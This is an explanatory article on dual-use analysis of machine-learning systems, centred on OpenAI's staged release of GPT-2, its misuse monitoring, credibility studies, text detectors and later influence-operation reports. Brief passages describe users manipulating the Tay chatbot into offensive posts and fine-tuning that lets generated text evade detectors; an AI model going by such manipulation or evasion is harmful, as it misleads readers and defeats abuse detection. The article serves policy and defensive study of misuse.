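# Dual-use analysis of machine-learning systems: weighing good uses against misuse during design and release

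## What dual use means and what a dual-use analysis contains

A machine-learning system is dual-use when it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. For instance, software that finds security holes in other software helps both engineers who want to fix them and intruders who want to exploit them. In a dual-use analysis, developers list the good and bad things people could do with a system, judge who would do them, and change the design or release accordingly. In machine learning, the practice drew wide attention in 2019, when OpenAI held back the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2 over fears of misuse. The term "dual use" is older. It comes from arms control and biology, and its meaning changed as it moved between fields.

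### Three senses of the term

*Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026) credits the term "dual use" to the US Office of Technology Assessment, which in the 1990s wanted to stress that the technologies behind weapons of mass destruction also had peaceful uses. The earliest example in *Dual-use, quantum technologies, and responsible innovation* comes from a 1993 text whose writers already took the idea for granted.

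Export law has kept this first sense. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) defines dual-use items as items, including software and technology, that have both civil and military uses, and adds anything that could help someone make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Annex I lists the controlled items, from reactor parts to lasers, and an exporter needs an authorisation to send any of them out of the Union. National authorities can also require an authorisation for unlisted items if they learn of a weapons use, or of a military use in a country under an arms embargo. The 2021 text has a similar rule for covert surveillance tools that a buyer may use for internal repression, so export controls no longer rest only on the distinction between civil and military use.

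Under the regulation, putting controlled software online for people outside the Union counts as an export, but a general note exempts software "in the public domain" from nearly all of the list. The controls therefore apply to a sale to one foreign buyer but mostly don't apply to giving everyone the same program, which is the choice a developer weighs in a release decision. The newest version of the list took effect on 20 November 2026. AEB's *Check your material master*, a guide from a maker of export-control software, reports additions such as chipmaking equipment and some information-security libraries, but no AI models.

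In the life sciences, concern about dual use shifted from equipment to knowledge. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* links this shift to an influential 2004 US report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, which identified research itself as a source of danger. US officials then wrote a policy on "dual use research of concern". Its 2012 and 2014 versions covered 15 agents and toxins and seven categories of experiment, according to the *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, a page from ASPR, the federal office for health emergencies.

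The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) defined "dual use research" as any legitimate research whose results could serve benevolent or harmful purposes. Almost any research fits that definition, so only the narrower category of research "of concern" distinguishes between projects. That category covered dual use research from which specialists could reasonably anticipate results that would pose a significant threat with little or no modification. "Reasonably anticipated" meant that specialists would expect the outcome with a non-trivial likelihood, which excluded experiments where it was possible but highly unlikely.

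*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, replaced that policy and does not define dual use. It bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work with a biological agent that could bring about one of seven outcomes, such as easier transmission, with serious consequences for society. Purely computational research, including the use of software to design novel agents, is still permitted unless a foreign entity of concern takes part. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make such an agent.

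AI developers mostly use the third sense. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that AI can be put toward civilian and military uses "and more broadly, toward beneficial and harmful ends". Their report grew out of a 2017 Oxford workshop and has 26 authors from universities, companies, think tanks and advocacy groups. Schmid, Riebe and Reuter (2022), in *Dual-Use and Trustworthy?*, cite it as part of a wider shift towards defining dual use by social benefit and harm.

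A program that writes scam emails tailored to each victim can be dual-use in the broad sense without being so in the two narrow ones. An export official would normally have no reason to stop it, and a biosafety reviewer would never see it, but Brundage and colleagues treat it as a central example. The broad sense also doesn't necessarily include everything the narrow ones cover. A radar part for a friendly army is a textbook dual-use item in export law, but whether its military use is harmful depends on what one thinks of the army.

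### Malicious reuse and its two exclusions

"Beneficial and harmful" is so broad that some researchers have looked for a narrower definition. Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023), in *Thorny Roses*, looked for one that suits natural language processing, the field that builds systems for handling human language. They found that the EU's definition fits only some of the field's projects. They also rejected Hovy and Spruit's (2016) definition from within the field, "unintended consequences of research", because it leaves out deliberate misuse. After surveying colleagues, they defined dual use as the malicious reuse of artefacts developed without harmful intent. An artefact here is anything a project produces that others can reuse: a paper, code, a dataset, a trained model or a tool.

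Under this definition, a system is dual-use if its maker intends no harm but someone else could reuse it to cause harm deliberately. The definition therefore excludes harms that nobody intends, as well as systems whose main use is already harmful.

A translation model may turn a gender-neutral sentence about a doctor into one about a "he". Kaffee and colleagues exclude this case from dual use because the model has picked up a bias from its data and no one is reusing it maliciously. The harm is real, but the remedy is better data and testing, and listing threat actors would not help. This first exclusion covers only that type of harm, so the same model can still be dual-use. Respondents to the survey named surveillance and crime as misuses of machine translation, and a police force that runs a minority's private messages through the model to persecute its members is reusing it with malicious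 intent.

The second exclusion is harder to apply. Kaffee and colleagues exclude recidivism predictors, which estimate how likely a convicted person is to offend again, because they regard the primary use as harmful. They cite *Give Me Convenience and Give Her Death* (Leins, Lau and Baldwin, 2020), which examined a model for court decisions and found that it raised a question of primary use more than of dual use or misuse. A search for unintended uses would miss harm from the intended one. But many developers of such tools would reject the moral judgment that the primary use is harmful. Someone who believes that the predictor keeps low-risk people out of prison would call its main use good and start listing misuses. Analysts must therefore judge the primary use before they can apply the exclusion, and the definition gives no method for doing so.

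Kaffee and colleagues' definition of harm is also weak on state power. It covers only what they call violence and excludes "sanction", which is violence that those in power see as justified. Read literally, this could exclude the police force above if it believes its actions are justified. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) describes how such cases arise without a malicious actor. A system for mapping floods may later support border surveillance, and a category that rescuers use to find vulnerable people may later be treated as a sign of a security threat. An analysis that looks only for malicious outsiders will probably miss these changes in use.

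Kaffee and colleagues define dual use as an act, while the EU and Brundage and colleagues define it as a property that a system has before anyone abuses it. It is clearer to keep "dual use" for the property and "misuse" for the deliberate use of a system to cause harm.

### Why AI researchers cannot avoid dual-use work

Brundage and colleagues hold that AI is dual-use in the same sense as human intelligence. People use intelligence for many tasks, some benign and some harmful. AI research aims to automate such tasks, and techniques that work for the benign ones tend to work for the harmful ones. A drone that delivers packages needs much the same abilities as one that delivers explosives. Brundage and colleagues also count basic research into how AI works as dual-use, because better understanding and control of AI help whoever has them.

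Researchers may therefore be unable to avoid work that others can turn to harm. They can refuse to build a weapon, but it is harder to choose a branch of vision, language or planning research with no harmful application. Some specific projects may still call for special caution.

A dual-use analysis measures how much a technology could help someone misuse it, and technologies differ in this even if all of them are dual-use. A program that breaks into computers would help a criminal much more than a chess program would, though both count as AI. One could still object that a label which fits everything is useless. According to *Ethical prompting*, Manuel Heitor, who chairs an expert group on the European Commission's research programmes, came close to this objection in late 2024 when he held that it no longer makes sense to classify technologies as dual-use or not. He seems right about classification,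 but an analysis can still compare degrees of risk.

AI may be dual-use in the way that human intelligence is, but it could also change the scale of harm. Unlike a skilled person, according to the 2018 report, a trained system can work in many places at once, running in as many copies as there are computers for it, often at a lower cost than human labour. Other people can also reproduce many new algorithms within days or weeks.

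The report's four recommendations follow from this. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers. Researchers should let possible misuse influence what they work on, and alert the people affected when harm is foreseeable. The field should borrow methods from areas with more experience, such as computer security, and bring more kinds of people into the discussion. The report mostly raises questions about openness. It suggests studying risk assessment before publication, access through a central provider who keeps the technical details, and sharing only among vetted organisations. It also warns against citing misuse as an excuse for secrecy when the real motive is commercial.

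### The six parts of an analysis, with a worked example

A full dual-use analysis covers the artefact, its good uses, its misuses, the threat actors and what they would gain, the existing defences, and the options for design and release. In a hypothetical case, a hospital laboratory has built a tool that learns a person's voice from recordings and reads any typed text aloud in that voice, for patients whose illness is taking away their speech. A fraudster could use the same tool to phone a pensioner in her grandson's voice.

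The laboratory first has to establish what it would release. A paper explains the method to people who could rebuild the tool, while a finished app lets anyone with a phone use it. Between these are the code and the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. The laboratory also records what the tool can do. The most important finding here is that it can make a convincing copy of a voice from thirty seconds of recorded speech.

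**Good uses** need as much detail as the misuses, because an entry like "accessibility" is too vague to weigh against a specific fraud. The laboratory identifies two groups of patients. Some know they will lose their voice and can record hours of speech beforehand. Others have already lost it and have only a voicemail greeting or a few family videos. Without the tool, both groups depend on a generic synthetic voice.

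The list of misuses contains the fraudulent phone call, an attack on a bank that identifies customers by voice, fake recordings of politicians, and harassment. If the tool copies some accents badly, that is a defect to repair and belongs on a different list.

**Threat actors and uplift.** A threat actor is a person or group who might misuse the system, described by skill, resources and motive. Uplift is how much more that actor can do with the system than without it. Brundage and colleagues noted in 2018 that most people cannot imitate a voice, and expected AI to increase the number of people able to carry out an attack, the rate of attacks and the range of targets. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) reports the same concern about language models, whose helpful abilities can also lower the cost and expertise a scam requires. In the laboratory's case, a lone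 swindler with no technical training would gain a great deal from an app but little from a paper. A criminal gang could hire an engineer, so it would mainly save time, and an intelligence service probably already has something as good.

The analysis depends on what other tools are available. Companies were already selling voice imitation in 2018, so the laboratory has to estimate marginal risk, the risk that its release adds beyond what existing tools allow. If its tests show that rival products need five minutes of clean speech, the added risk falls on people who have only a short clip of themselves online, a far larger group than those with long recordings.

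**Defences.** The pensioner can hang up and ring her grandson on his usual number. Banks can stop accepting a voice as proof of identity. Brundage and colleagues saw no obvious reason why synthetic speech could not become indistinguishable from real recordings, unless someone designs ways to authenticate the real ones. Training people to listen for flaws is therefore a poor long-term plan. Delaying a release helps only if somebody uses the time to prepare. A bank might change its procedure in months, but millions of phone users will change their habits slowly.

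**Design and release options.** The laboratory could make the tool copy a voice only after the voice's owner reads out a sentence of consent. That would stop most strangers, but it would also shut out patients who can no longer speak, unless a clinician can vouch for them. Anyone who holds the weights could also delete the check, because it is a separate piece of code. Alternatively, the laboratory could build a model that needs an hour of speech to work. Patients who record early would lose almost nothing, and a swindler with a short clip would get nothing usable, but patients who have only a voicemail would be shut out too. Someone could try to make the model work with short clips by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further on new data, but that takes skill and recordings that a casual criminal lacks.

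On these invented facts, the laboratory does best to publish the weights of only the one-hour model, which adds little to what criminals can already buy. It keeps the thirty-second model on its own servers and lets clinics use it through a controlled interface (structured access), recording whose voice each clinic copies and on whose authority. If an equally good thirty-second tool becomes freely available next year, the restriction will protect hardly anyone and the laboratory can drop it. If the laboratory instead published the thirty-second model's weights and came to regret it, it could not recall the copies people had downloaded.

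## GPT-2: the list of uses and the nine-month staged release

The research company OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but published only a small version. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, so it could continue an opening sentence in a similar style. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. On familiar topics such as Brexit, about half of its attempts were reasonable. It did worse on technical topics, and it sometimes described fires burning under water.

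### The two lists of February 2019

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which announced GPT-2, contains a very short dual-use analysis. OpenAI expected systems like GPT-2 to lead to writing assistants, more capable dialogue agents, better speech recognition, and translation software that learns without matched pairs of sentences. It also imagined people using them to generate misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate spam, phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money), and abusive or fake social media posts. It allowed for further misuses that it could not yet anticipate.

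Each item was one line long. OpenAI did not say who would do these things or how much GPT-2 would help them, except to remark that malicious actors, some of them political, already used bots and fake accounts to harass people. Its one demonstration was a version of GPT-2, fine-tuned on Amazon reviews, that could write reviews for a chosen star rating and product category. Jack Clark, who headed OpenAI's policy team, later thought the forecasts had needed more support. In *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) recalled that the team had no experiment to support "impersonate others online", whereas a study comparing synthetic and real news articles had given the discussion some basis in fact.

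The narrow February list is best read as a list of misuses that a delay might affect. In the thesis *Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on interviews with OpenAI staff and other researchers, Shevlane points out that a laboratory that wants to slow the spread of a capability has to find one that is both risky and not yet widely available. Fluent text generation met that test in early 2019. A language model can also help with surveillance of people's writing, but existing models such as BERT could already classify and search text about as well, so withholding GPT-2 on that ground would have changed little.

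OpenAI withheld the weights of the larger models, the training data and the training code. It published a technical paper, code for generating text, and a model that MIT Technology Review put at about 8% of the size of the full one. It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce its results. It aimed only to limit how many organisations would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today".

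A senior member of OpenAI's staff told Shevlane that they had wanted to withhold GPT-2 because of possible misuse but also as "a symbolic thing". They expected progress to speed up, and thought that a field that had never practised holding anything back would not be ready to do so when it mattered. They also wanted to frame the debate before someone else released a similar model in the usual way. In January 2019, Google researchers had published a post that mentioned long, realistic articles as an exciting application of such a model.

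OpenAI intended the delay both as protection against misuse and as practice for later releases. The delay made sense as protection only if GPT-2 was dangerous and other groups were slow to copy it, but it could succeed as practice even if the model turned out to be harmless. Much of the disagreement about GPT-2 is hard to settle because these two aims have to be judged on different evidence.

### Four releases in nine months

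In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It introduced the term "staged release" in May, in an update to the original post, when it published the next model. In its early posts, OpenAI gave the sizes of the two smallest models as 117 and 345 million parameters, but it later gave them as 124 and 355 million.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published alongside |
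|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Technical paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Samples of text from all four models, a simple detector, part of the training text |
| August | 774 million | First version of a report on social impacts, a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | Updated report, a stronger detector |

OpenAI named the factors behind its May release of the 345-million-parameter model. It had considered how easily various users could get coherent text from each size of model, how much a person still had to help, and when other groups were likely to build and publish something similar. It had also considered how people were already using GPT-2, what experts could infer about uses that nobody could observe, demonstrations such as the review generator, demand for the model for beneficial purposes, and advice from outsiders. OpenAI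 judged the new model riskier than the one already public but substantially less risky than the largest. It also thought that many groups could already train a model as capable as the 345-million-parameter one.

This is an argument about marginal risk, and it covers most parts of a full analysis. But OpenAI did not say how much weight it gave each factor, or what finding would have led it to wait. It said it was still uncertain about some of the factors.

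By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It reported that 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, and said such results made it more cautious about releasing language models. It published the 774-million-parameter model in the same post. It planned to release the largest model within a few months, though a partner's findings or misuse of the new model could still change that plan.

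Neither did, and the largest model came out in November. Other groups had released bigger models since August, and Shevlane estimates that a malicious actor had to wait only about four to seven months to download a model comparable to the full GPT-2. A senior OpenAI employee admitted in an interview that the spread of such models had contributed to the decision to release it. OpenAI explained that it had kept to its schedule anyway to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. By then the delay did very little to prevent misuse, and its main remaining value was as practice for future staged releases.

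### Three tiers of threat actors

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) reports what OpenAI and its partners learned between the releases. It divides threat actors into three tiers by skill and resources.

The lowest tier consists of people with few skills and little money, who may be motivated by ideology or simply curious. The standard example is the Twitter users who manipulated Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from the people who talked to it. They sent it offensive phrases until it produced offensive posts, and Microsoft took it down. GPT-2 does not learn from its users this way, but anyone can give it a hateful opening and ask it to continue.

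People in the middle tier can program moderately well and could build a product, such as a tool for web spam or a bot that fills a forum with fake posts. The top tier consists of advanced persistent threats, the security term for skilled, well-funded and often state-backed groups with a long-term agenda.

OpenAI's staff monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements, and consulted security experts and policymakers in defence and intelligence. They found people talking about misusing GPT-2, but no misuse. The talk, which the team attributed to press coverage of the February announcement, had declined by mid-May. The people involved showed little understanding of machine learning. Programmers had connected GPT-2 to Reddit and to the chat service Discord, which worried the team because malicious groups organise there, but nobody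 seemed close to a finished malicious product. By November some people were discussing spam and phishing, but the team still found no code. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that the lower tiers were a less immediate threat than they had thought.

The conclusion seems fair for those tiers. Such groups often plan in the open, so a search that finds no code and few plans is real evidence. The same result is almost worthless as evidence about states, because a competent state operation would leave no trace on a public forum whether or not it used GPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that they could not rule out misuse by states, and they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. The monitoring was therefore weakest for the tier they considered most likely to have the resources and motivation for misuse.

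This blind spot matters less for the release decision than it might seem. Shevlane puts the computing cost of reproducing GPT-2 at about 25,000 to 50,000 dollars, which is trivial for a state. Withholding the weights would have delayed an intelligence service only briefly, and Solaiman and colleagues expected staged release to affect mainly the low and middle tiers. The blind spot is a bigger problem for anyone who cites the lack of observed misuse in 2019 as proof that there was no danger.

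The evidence is also weaker because the 774-million-parameter model had been public for only eleven weeks when OpenAI released the largest one. Solaiman and colleagues noted that it takes a long time to build such tools into a working operation, so finding no operations after eleven weeks would be unsurprising even if several were being prepared. They promised to keep monitoring, but their findings stop in November 2019 and cover no period in which the public had the full model. If evidence of misuse had emerged after that, OpenAI could have warned the people affected but could not have reversed the release.

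### The good uses people found

The report also has a table of good uses the team had observed, grouped under software engineering, writing, art, entertainment and health. Deep TabNine, a tool for programmers, used GPT-2 to complete lines of code. Grammarly published research on using it to correct grammar, and Hugging Face, which builds language software, made an online editor in which people could generate text as they wrote. Others made poems, chatbots and a game called *AI Dungeon*. The one medical entry was a system for answering health questions, which its developer presented only as a proof of concept.

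OpenAI's February list of uses was only partly right, and the company had as much trouble foreseeing benefits as harms. Writing assistants and dialogue agents had arrived, but translation and speech recognition do not appear in the table. Code completion, one of the most practical uses in the table, was not on the list.

The table also doesn't include the number of users or an estimate of what any of these tools was worth to them. Solaiman and colleagues took the variety of early uses as a reason to expect more benefit from larger models. That is plausible, but the question in November was how much more the 1.5-billion-parameter model would help people write good poems or correct code than the 774-million one, and the table doesn't compare the two. The team did ask how much more harm the larger model could do, and considered the answer carefully.

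### What four research partners could test

OpenAI gave four outside groups early access to the larger models. Researchers at Cornell University studied how readily people believe machine-written disinformation. The Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism studied how extremists could use GPT-2. A group at the University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting text from fine-tuned versions of the model. A University of Oregon group studied the model's biases, a separate issue from misuse.

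Partners either received a model under a non-commercial agreement or worked through a secure interface. The agreement required them to report on their work every four weeks and to show OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it. OpenAI could refuse permission to publish only on safety grounds.

Four groups could do only a limited amount of research. Shevlane argues that the arrangement made little use of the wider research community, which had to wait for each public release, and that this pushed some researchers to build copies of the model. Within OpenAI, a member of the policy team warned a senior colleague in April 2019 that they were "nowhere near where we need to be" in research to support good decisions.

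The Middlebury study demonstrated misuse most clearly. Newhouse, Blazakis and McGuffie collected writings from four extremist ideologies (white supremacy, jihadist Islamism, anarchism and Marxism-Leninism) and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2 on each. They gave every copy the same neutral opening, then compared the outputs by counting distinctive words and using software to group the texts by topic. Each copy used the vocabulary of its sources, and the texts fell into fairly clear ideological groups.

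In one lapse, the white-supremacist copy produced several lines attacking Christianity before returning to its usual theme, apparently because one of its sources sets out arguments against Christianity in order to rebut them. A bigger limitation is that the researchers had not yet asked any readers to judge the texts or compared the effort with writing propaganda by hand. They showed that someone could produce extremist text with GPT-2, but not how much it would help a real group.

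Marginal risk again explains why OpenAI reported this finding in the same post that released the full model. Anyone who wanted to fine-tune GPT-2 for propaganda could already do it with the 774-million-parameter version, so the decision depended on how much the largest model would add to the risk. The Cornell study was the main attempt to measure that.

### Credibility scores and the size of the last step

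Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of the organisation Politiwatch had each model continue a *New York Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship from its first sentence. In their early tests, a person picked out the most readable results. In the later test, they used a program that only removed stray text such as advertisements, which is closer to how a spammer would work. Two hundred people per model then read one story each and rated its believability, accuracy and clarity from 1 to 4. Kreps and McCain rescaled the sum of the three ratings to a scale of 1 to 10.

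The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07 on average, the 774-million model 6.72 and the 1.5-billion model 6.91. Each step roughly doubled the number of parameters, but the second raised the score by only 0.19, less than a third of the first increase of 0.65.

Three ratings from 1 to 4 add up to between 3 and 12, so the simplest way to get a score from 1 to 10 is to subtract 2. If the score was calculated this way, one point equals one point on one of the three questions. The step from 355 million to 774 million parameters then had the same effect as 65 of every 100 readers raising one answer by one point. The step to 1.5 billion parameters had the same effect as 19 of every 100 readers doing so. With 200 readers per model, the researchers could not distinguish this second increase from chance, though they expected it to become significant in a larger sample. OpenAI wrote that the small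 increase made it more inclined to release the model.

The largest model had more of an advantage over the 774-million-parameter model among top-rated stories than its average suggests. This matters for misuse because a propagandist can generate a hundred articles and publish only the best five. Of 200 readers, 38 rated the largest model's story at 9 or above, compared with 28 for the smaller model. Those totals include 19 and 14 readers, respectively, who gave full marks on all three questions. The samples are small, however, and the gap could be partly due to chance.

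All the stories also came from one opening sentence about one event. The survey measured their credibility as news, which is relevant to the first of OpenAI's four forecast misuses but much less so to spam, harassment or impersonation. It tested the models without fine-tuning, and the Middlebury researchers found that fine-tuning tends to make GPT-2's text seem more human.

Judging a staged release one step at a time can understate the total change. The last step looked small partly because OpenAI itself had published the 774-million-parameter model in August. The full GPT-2 scored 6.91, which is 0.84 points above the 355-million-parameter model's 6.07. A developer who divides a release into enough stages can make each one look minor, so the total change deserves a separate judgment. OpenAI could reply that other groups had also published large models by November, and that the baseline would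 have risen even without its August release.

Readers' comments were perhaps more worrying than the scores. One reader noticed that a story had the United States and North Korea fighting two nuclear wars, but another reader of the same model's work called a story "very well researched". Readers often noticed errors but explained them away because the story as a whole seemed plausible. Several suspected fake news, but none of them said they thought a machine had written it.

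### What 95% accuracy means for a detector

Software might recognise machine-written text when readers can't. OpenAI trained a detector based on RoBERTa, a different language model, and tested it on 5,000 web texts by people and 5,000 texts by GPT-2. The detector correctly classified about 95% of texts from the largest GPT-2 model.

This sounds better than it is, because half of the texts in the test were synthetic. Suppose a website receives 10,000 posts, 1% of them synthetic, and the detector misclassifies 5% of each kind.

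- Of the 100 synthetic posts, it flags 95 and misses 5.
- Of the 9,900 posts by people, it wrongly flags 5%, which is 495.
- It raises 95 + 495 = 590 alarms, of which 95 are right. That is about 16%.

Roughly five out of six alarms would be false, flagging posts written by people. Synthetic posts are so rare here that the detector's small error rate on human posts produces more alarms than its high success rate on synthetic ones, even though the detector is no worse than it was in the laboratory.

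In August, OpenAI had estimated that a working system would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. By the same calculation, accuracy that high would make most alarms correct. At 99.9%, the detector would catch nearly all of the 100 synthetic posts and wrongly flag about 10 written by people, so about 91% of its alarms would be correct. At 99.99%, about 99% would be.

Real conditions are also harder than the test. The detector was less accurate on short texts, and its accuracy passed 90% only at around 70 English words, which is longer than many social media comments. An adversary can also change the model. When OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of an earlier, simpler detector fell to 76%. OpenAI published the new detector to help research but admitted that it would also help people who wanted to evade it.

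An imperfect detector could still be useful against a whole network of accounts. The Middlebury group tested the detector that came with Grover, a model from another laboratory, on extremist texts from the group's own fine-tuned model. The detector missed most of them but almost never flagged human writing. The researchers argued that investigators have grounds for suspicion if even one or two per cent of a network's posts are flagged as synthetic. That works only if false alarms are much rarer than one per cent, and the sample in this experiment was small. Because text detection is imperfect, Solaiman and colleagues recommended combining it with human judgment and with metadata, such as an account's writing speed and the number of accounts sharing one internet address.

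OpenAI said in November that a 95% detection rate was not high enough for a detector to work alone. The case for the final release therefore rested mainly on the small increase in credibility over the previous model's text, the lack of visible misuse, and the existence of other models.

### The four forecasts in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI now publishes regular reports on the people it bans from ChatGPT, its later chatbot. The reports can be used to check the 2019 list, although ChatGPT is a very different technology from GPT-2. They include some counterpart to each of the four forecast misuses, and the closest match is for fake and abusive content on social media.

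OpenAI's June 2026 report *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* describes two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. Members of the first posed as Americans and had ChatGPT write short comments that blamed data centres for high electricity bills. The second produced large batches of comments and cartoons about American tariffs and technology policy. One of its users called the accounts he ran a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform. Some of the work was abuse aimed at individuals, such as the first group's request for insults against the Chinese dissident Li Ying. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks.

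These operations were close to what OpenAI had feared in 2019, but most of the posts it identified got little or no response, and it placed the activity in the lowest category of a scale that measures how far an influence operation spreads. OpenAI has an interest in the issue, since it relies heavily on data centres and was itself a target of a related network of accounts. Its finding of negligible impact carries some weight because it would have more reason to exaggerate the threat than to understate it.

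Some later cases of fraud resemble spam and phishing. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes scammers who used ChatGPT to write text messages to strangers, fake job offers and material for romance scams. The messages could be more engaging than traditional ones and less obviously written by a non-native speaker. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) had already described comment spam apparently from the Philippines and a probable scam from Cambodia involving fake paid tasks. Most of these cases are not phishing in the narrow sense of stealing passwords, but OpenAI's concern about spam and phishing was broadly right.

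The impersonation OpenAI worried about in 2019 has occurred, but mostly with made-up people. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* lists fake legal services and romance scams among the February cases, and the Chinese operators in the June report invented American workers, students and mothers. These cases offer less support for OpenAI's more specific worry that a model would write email in the name of a real person.

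Misleading news articles, the misuse OpenAI had studied most carefully, are less prominent. The second Chinese group generated some articles but mainly produced short comments. The first group posted its comments with links to genuine news stories. Adding a slanted comment to a real article takes less work than fabricating an article, and the result is harder to refute. The Cornell survey could not have revealed a preference for this approach because it tested only whole articles.

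Other misuses were not on the list. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes cyber operations that followed well-known patterns. The Chinese operators also asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins, help with their internal reports, and the design of a system to monitor public opinion online. The 2019 list had left out the kind of surveillance involved in the last request. Clark names another omission, low-grade text that people publish online to make money, which he considered probably the most disruptive use of language models by 2024. Its producers usually intend no harm, so a list of malicious uses would not have included it.

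Forum monitoring could not show whether states would use such models, but the later reports also help answer that question. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), one user with ties to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to edit status reports about covert operations against critics at home and abroad. OpenAI concluded from these requests that the police were running a large and sustained effort. ChatGPT had refused to help the same user plan a campaign against the Japanese prime minister.

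OpenAI could see this because ChatGPT runs on its own servers, where it can examine what an account has asked for. It could not see what people did with GPT-2 after downloading it. Even now it sees only the part of an operation that passes through its service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat actors combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts and may use several models in one operation. According to the June 2026 report, the Chinese "cyber special operations" rely heavily on open-weight Chinese models that the operators run themselves. The documented cases are therefore a minimum count and cannot be used to estimate how common each misuse is.

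These cases don't show that withholding GPT-2 was necessary, because they involve far more capable models and happened several years later. Clark concluded in 2024 that everything on the list had happened, but mostly with much better systems, later than the team had expected and, so far, with less serious effects. He thought that people who understand a technology can often foresee what others will do with it, but are poor at judging when it will happen, on what scale and with how much harm.

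Clark attributed part of the error to how the team had imagined the threat actor. They had asked what an evil version of OpenAI would do with GPT-2, although few organisations had comparable skill and money. Misuse grew when products became simple enough for anyone to use. Solaiman and colleagues had warned in November 2019 that an easy public interface could let unskilled actors produce synthetic text, and that nobody could say when this would happen. The warning was sound, but it concerned a future product and gave little reason to withhold GPT-2's weights.

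### Recommendations from the 2019 report

One of the three recommendations Solaiman and colleagues made to AI developers was to build ways for laboratories to talk to each other before they publish. Before the February announcement, OpenAI did not know whether or how soon other laboratories would release similar models, and it mostly failed to find out how far replication attempts had got. It therefore lacked important information when it decided to withhold the model, because the effect of withholding a model depends on what others do.

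The report also calls for better ways to involve outsiders in risk analysis. OpenAI had negotiated access terms with each partner separately, which was slow. The report suggests vetting researchers once and then giving them access to several models on the same terms, as some genetics databases do. More partners would bring more expertise but also a greater chance of a leak or theft, and private access could put researchers with little computing power at a disadvantage.

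The remaining recommendation was to develop frameworks for trading off benefits against harms. After nine months of monitoring and partner studies, Solaiman and colleagues could describe many of the considerations on each side, but they had no common measure for comparing an hour saved for a programmer with a forum full of fake posts. They wrote that they "found weighing both [harms and benefits] pre-publication was difficult" and that a principled method was urgently needed.

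## Grover, the GPT-2 copies and the question of whom publication helps

OpenAI delayed GPT-2 because it expected early publication to do more for people who would misuse the model than for people who would guard against misuse. Many researchers disagreed. Some saw no danger in GPT-2, while others thought such models were dangerous and wanted them published so that defenders could study them.

The delay also had supporters outside OpenAI. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, a 2019 essay in The Gradient, argues that fake media had never been so easy to generate and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. This was its reply to the common objection that people had been faking pictures with Photoshop for years.

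### Two students publish a copy, and a third does not

In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, trained and published their own version of GPT-2. Neither had a background in language modelling, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI* in the newsletter The Batch. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, report that the students wanted to show how easily a malicious actor could do the same, which would make partial publication futile. Gokaslan also told them that OpenAI's delay of several months was too long. People who find a software flaw often wait only about a month before publishing it.

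The students had argued that withholding GPT-2 was futile, and their copy was good evidence that replication was easy. If two newcomers could manage it, so could a criminal group with some money and a competent programmer. But the students could have shown this by describing what they had built, without releasing the weights. Publishing the weights made withholding GPT-2 even less effective, because people who could never have trained the model could now download it.

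Connor Leahy, then a student in Munich, had made the opposite choice two months earlier. He had built his own version of GPT-2 and announced that he would release it, but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI's staff and others. In his essay *The Hacker Learns to Trust* (2019), he explained that he was thinking mainly of systems that would come after GPT-2. He expected that some laboratory would eventually build something truly dangerous and would need to be able to withhold it without outsiders rushing to publish copies.

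Leahy's argument holds even if GPT-2 was harmless, because it concerns the habits of the field. It is close to OpenAI's wish to practise for later releases. Its weakness is that one person's restraint doesn't stop others from publishing. Leahy's restraint delayed a public copy by about two months at most.

Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, argued for openness on two different grounds. He first criticised OpenAI's delay because he thought such models were not dangerous. Later in 2019, his team published a more precisely controllable language model, CTRL, in full and without delay. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, he by then accepted that these models carried dangers but saw them as a reason for more openness, because researchers need access to the tools to expose malicious uses and guard against them. He compared this to information security research.

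Socher first recommended publication because he thought the models were safe, and later because he thought they were dangerous. He could reasonably change his mind, and his second position is not absurd, but it needs evidence that defenders would gain more from the model than attackers. A comparison with computer security doesn't provide that evidence.

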